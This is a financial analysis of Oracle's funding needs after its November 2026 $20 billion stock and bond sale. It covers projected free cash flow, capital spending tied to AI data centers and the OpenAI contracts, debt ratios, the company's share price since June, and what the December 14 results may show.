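To produce $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal year 2029, Oracle would probably have to cut its capital spending to less than half of what it plans for 2027. Revenue would be about $166 billion in 2029 if it grew at a steady rate from $90 billion in fiscal year 2027 to $225 billion in 2030. In fiscal year 2026, operations brought in 41 cents of cash for each dollar of revenue, excluding prepayments. The same ratio would bring in about $68 billion in 2029, leaving $38 billion for capital spending, about 60% less than Oracle plans for 2027. If operations brought in 50 cents per dollar, it could spend $53 billion. Rent on new data centers and revenue that customers have already paid for would both reduce the cash brought in per dollar of revenue.

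It would be hard for Oracle to make such a cut and still meet its revenue target. On the same path, revenue has to grow by another $59 billion in fiscal year 2030. If all of that growth came from contracts priced like OpenAI's, Oracle would need about 4.4 gigawatts of new capacity. The equipment would cost roughly $135 billion at the rate implied by Morningstar's estimate for 2027. Oracle could buy some of it during the peak years, and customers would probably have to supply much of the rest. But a customer that brings its own chips pays Oracle less for each gigawatt.

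Ehsan thought the backlog was the plan's strongest support, because Oracle expects to turn about half of the $664 billion backlog into revenue within 36 months. But OpenAI accounts for about half of the backlog, and OpenAI's revenue has fallen behind its own plan. Ehsan thought the financing was the weakest part, because prepayments and customer-supplied hardware make Oracle more dependent on a few large AI companies.

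Oracle is also aiming for net debt below 3.5 times adjusted EBITDA in fiscal year 2029. Net debt, which is debt minus cash, was about $89 billion at the end of August, or 3.0 times fiscal year 2026 EBITDA. If the target excludes leases, Oracle already meets it and has room to let the ratio rise. If the target includes leases, it is roughly the ratio that S&P calculated in May.

### The limit lasted five days

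The $20 billion in October's limit was the same money that Oracle had said in June it still needed on top of its at-the-market sale. Maxson told investors that she had already announced "up to US$20-billion in funding for the remainder of our fiscal 2027". She added a promise that it would be the last. Oracle planned to raise half from shares and half from debt.

Oracle sold all $10 billion of the stock on Monday, November 2. Ehsan (2026), in *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*, saw the speed of the sale as a sign of urgency. The shares sold for $116 each, 11.2% below the previous Friday's close, EconoTimes reported. Oracle had to issue 86.2 million shares, but would have needed only about 50 million at the price before its June results.

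The bond sale went against the expectation in Oracle's June release, but it fit the looser wording of that day's call. Investors who relied on the release had reason to feel misled about the timing, but not about the amount, since Oracle raised $40 billion as planned. Of that, $30 billion came from shareholders.

Oracle now cannot raise any more new money from investors before June 2030 without breaking its promise. The limit does not cover loans that replace old ones, and it does not appear to cover leases, prepayments or vendor financing, in which a supplier lets Oracle pay later. Oracle could therefore owe much more and still keep its promise.

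A rough estimate shows whether the money is enough for the rest of fiscal year 2027:

| September 2026 to May 2027 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash on August 31 | 36.4 |
| Shares and bonds sold in November, after fees | +19.9 |
| Cash from operations, including prepayments and timing effects | +36 |
| Capital spending | −64 |
| Dividends | −5 |
| Debt due for repayment | −3 |
| **Cash left at the end of May 2027** | **about 20** |

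The estimate uses the middle of Oracle's spending range and $22.5 billion of prepayments and timing effects for the full year, and assumes that the rest of Oracle's operating cash grows as fast as revenue. Oracle would enter fiscal year 2028 with about $20 billion, and it does not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of that year. Two more quarters like the one that ended in August would use $11 billion, and dividends would use another $3 billion. That would leave about $6 billion, which a delay at one campus could use up.

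### The shares after June 11

Most of the fall in Oracle's shares came after June 11. They lost $17 that day and another $53 by the end of October.

| Date in 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| May 29 | $225.78 |
| June 10 | $201.26 |
| June 11 | $184.10 |
| End of June | About $147 |
| Early August | About $129 |
| October 27 | About $131 |
| October 28 | $144.54 |
| October 30 | $130.67 |
| November 2 (price of new shares) | $116.00 |

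The shares fell about 35% over June, including about 20% after June 11. The cause of the later fall is uncertain. Oracle published its annual report on June 22, but the lease commitments in it were only slightly higher than in December. SpaceX's shares also fell sharply that day, so investors may have been selling expensive AI companies in general.

Oracle's own share sale may have pushed the price down further. At an average price of $150, Oracle would have sold 133 million shares. Spread over the 56 trading days from June 11 to the end of August, that is 2.4 million a day, or 8% of ordinary trading. Sales of that size are unlikely to explain a fall this large. S&P's downgrade on July 9 gave investors another reason to sell.

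Good results did little to reverse the decline. Reuters' *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026) page also carries a September 11 headline that Oracle's shares rose after its results, but FN2 recorded a fall of 1.7%. An early gain may have faded. The October rally disappeared even faster. By Friday, October 30, before Oracle announced the November sale, the shares had returned to their level before the investor day.

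Oracle's shares slipped 3.5% in early trading on November 2, when the company filed its plans. Hess (2026), in *Oracle to sell US$20 billion in stocks and bonds as concerns grow*, saw the drop as a sign that investors were growing wary of debt taken on before the AI revenue arrives. The next day the shares were up 6% by late morning. Moadel (2026), in *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding*, linked the gain to relief that the sale was over, but CoreWeave rose 7% that morning, so Oracle's news was probably only part of the reason. On December 4, after the reports about OpenAI's revenue, Oracle's shares fell 9.4% in a day.

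### What the December 14 results can settle

The next results, for September to November, will show whether revenue grew by the 30% to 34% that Oracle forecast and whether capital spending has slowed. If Oracle spends much more than $22 billion in the quarter, it will have to cut back sharply by May or exceed its annual plan again. Free cash flow will be a better test than it was in September if Oracle receives fewer prepayments. Oracle could also confirm the opening date in New Mexico and update its lease commitments.

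Oracle's cash balance will include almost $20 billion from the November sale, so a higher balance will not mean that the business has stopped using cash. Adjusted earnings will probably be 14% to 18% lower than a year earlier, because the 2025 quarter included the gain from selling Ampere. Excluding that gain, Oracle expects growth of 21% to 25%.

The results cannot show whether OpenAI will pay for what it has ordered, because its $300 billion contract starts in 2027. It is also too early to check the October cash forecast. Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow until the quarter that begins in December 2027, and it would normally report that quarter's results in March 2028.
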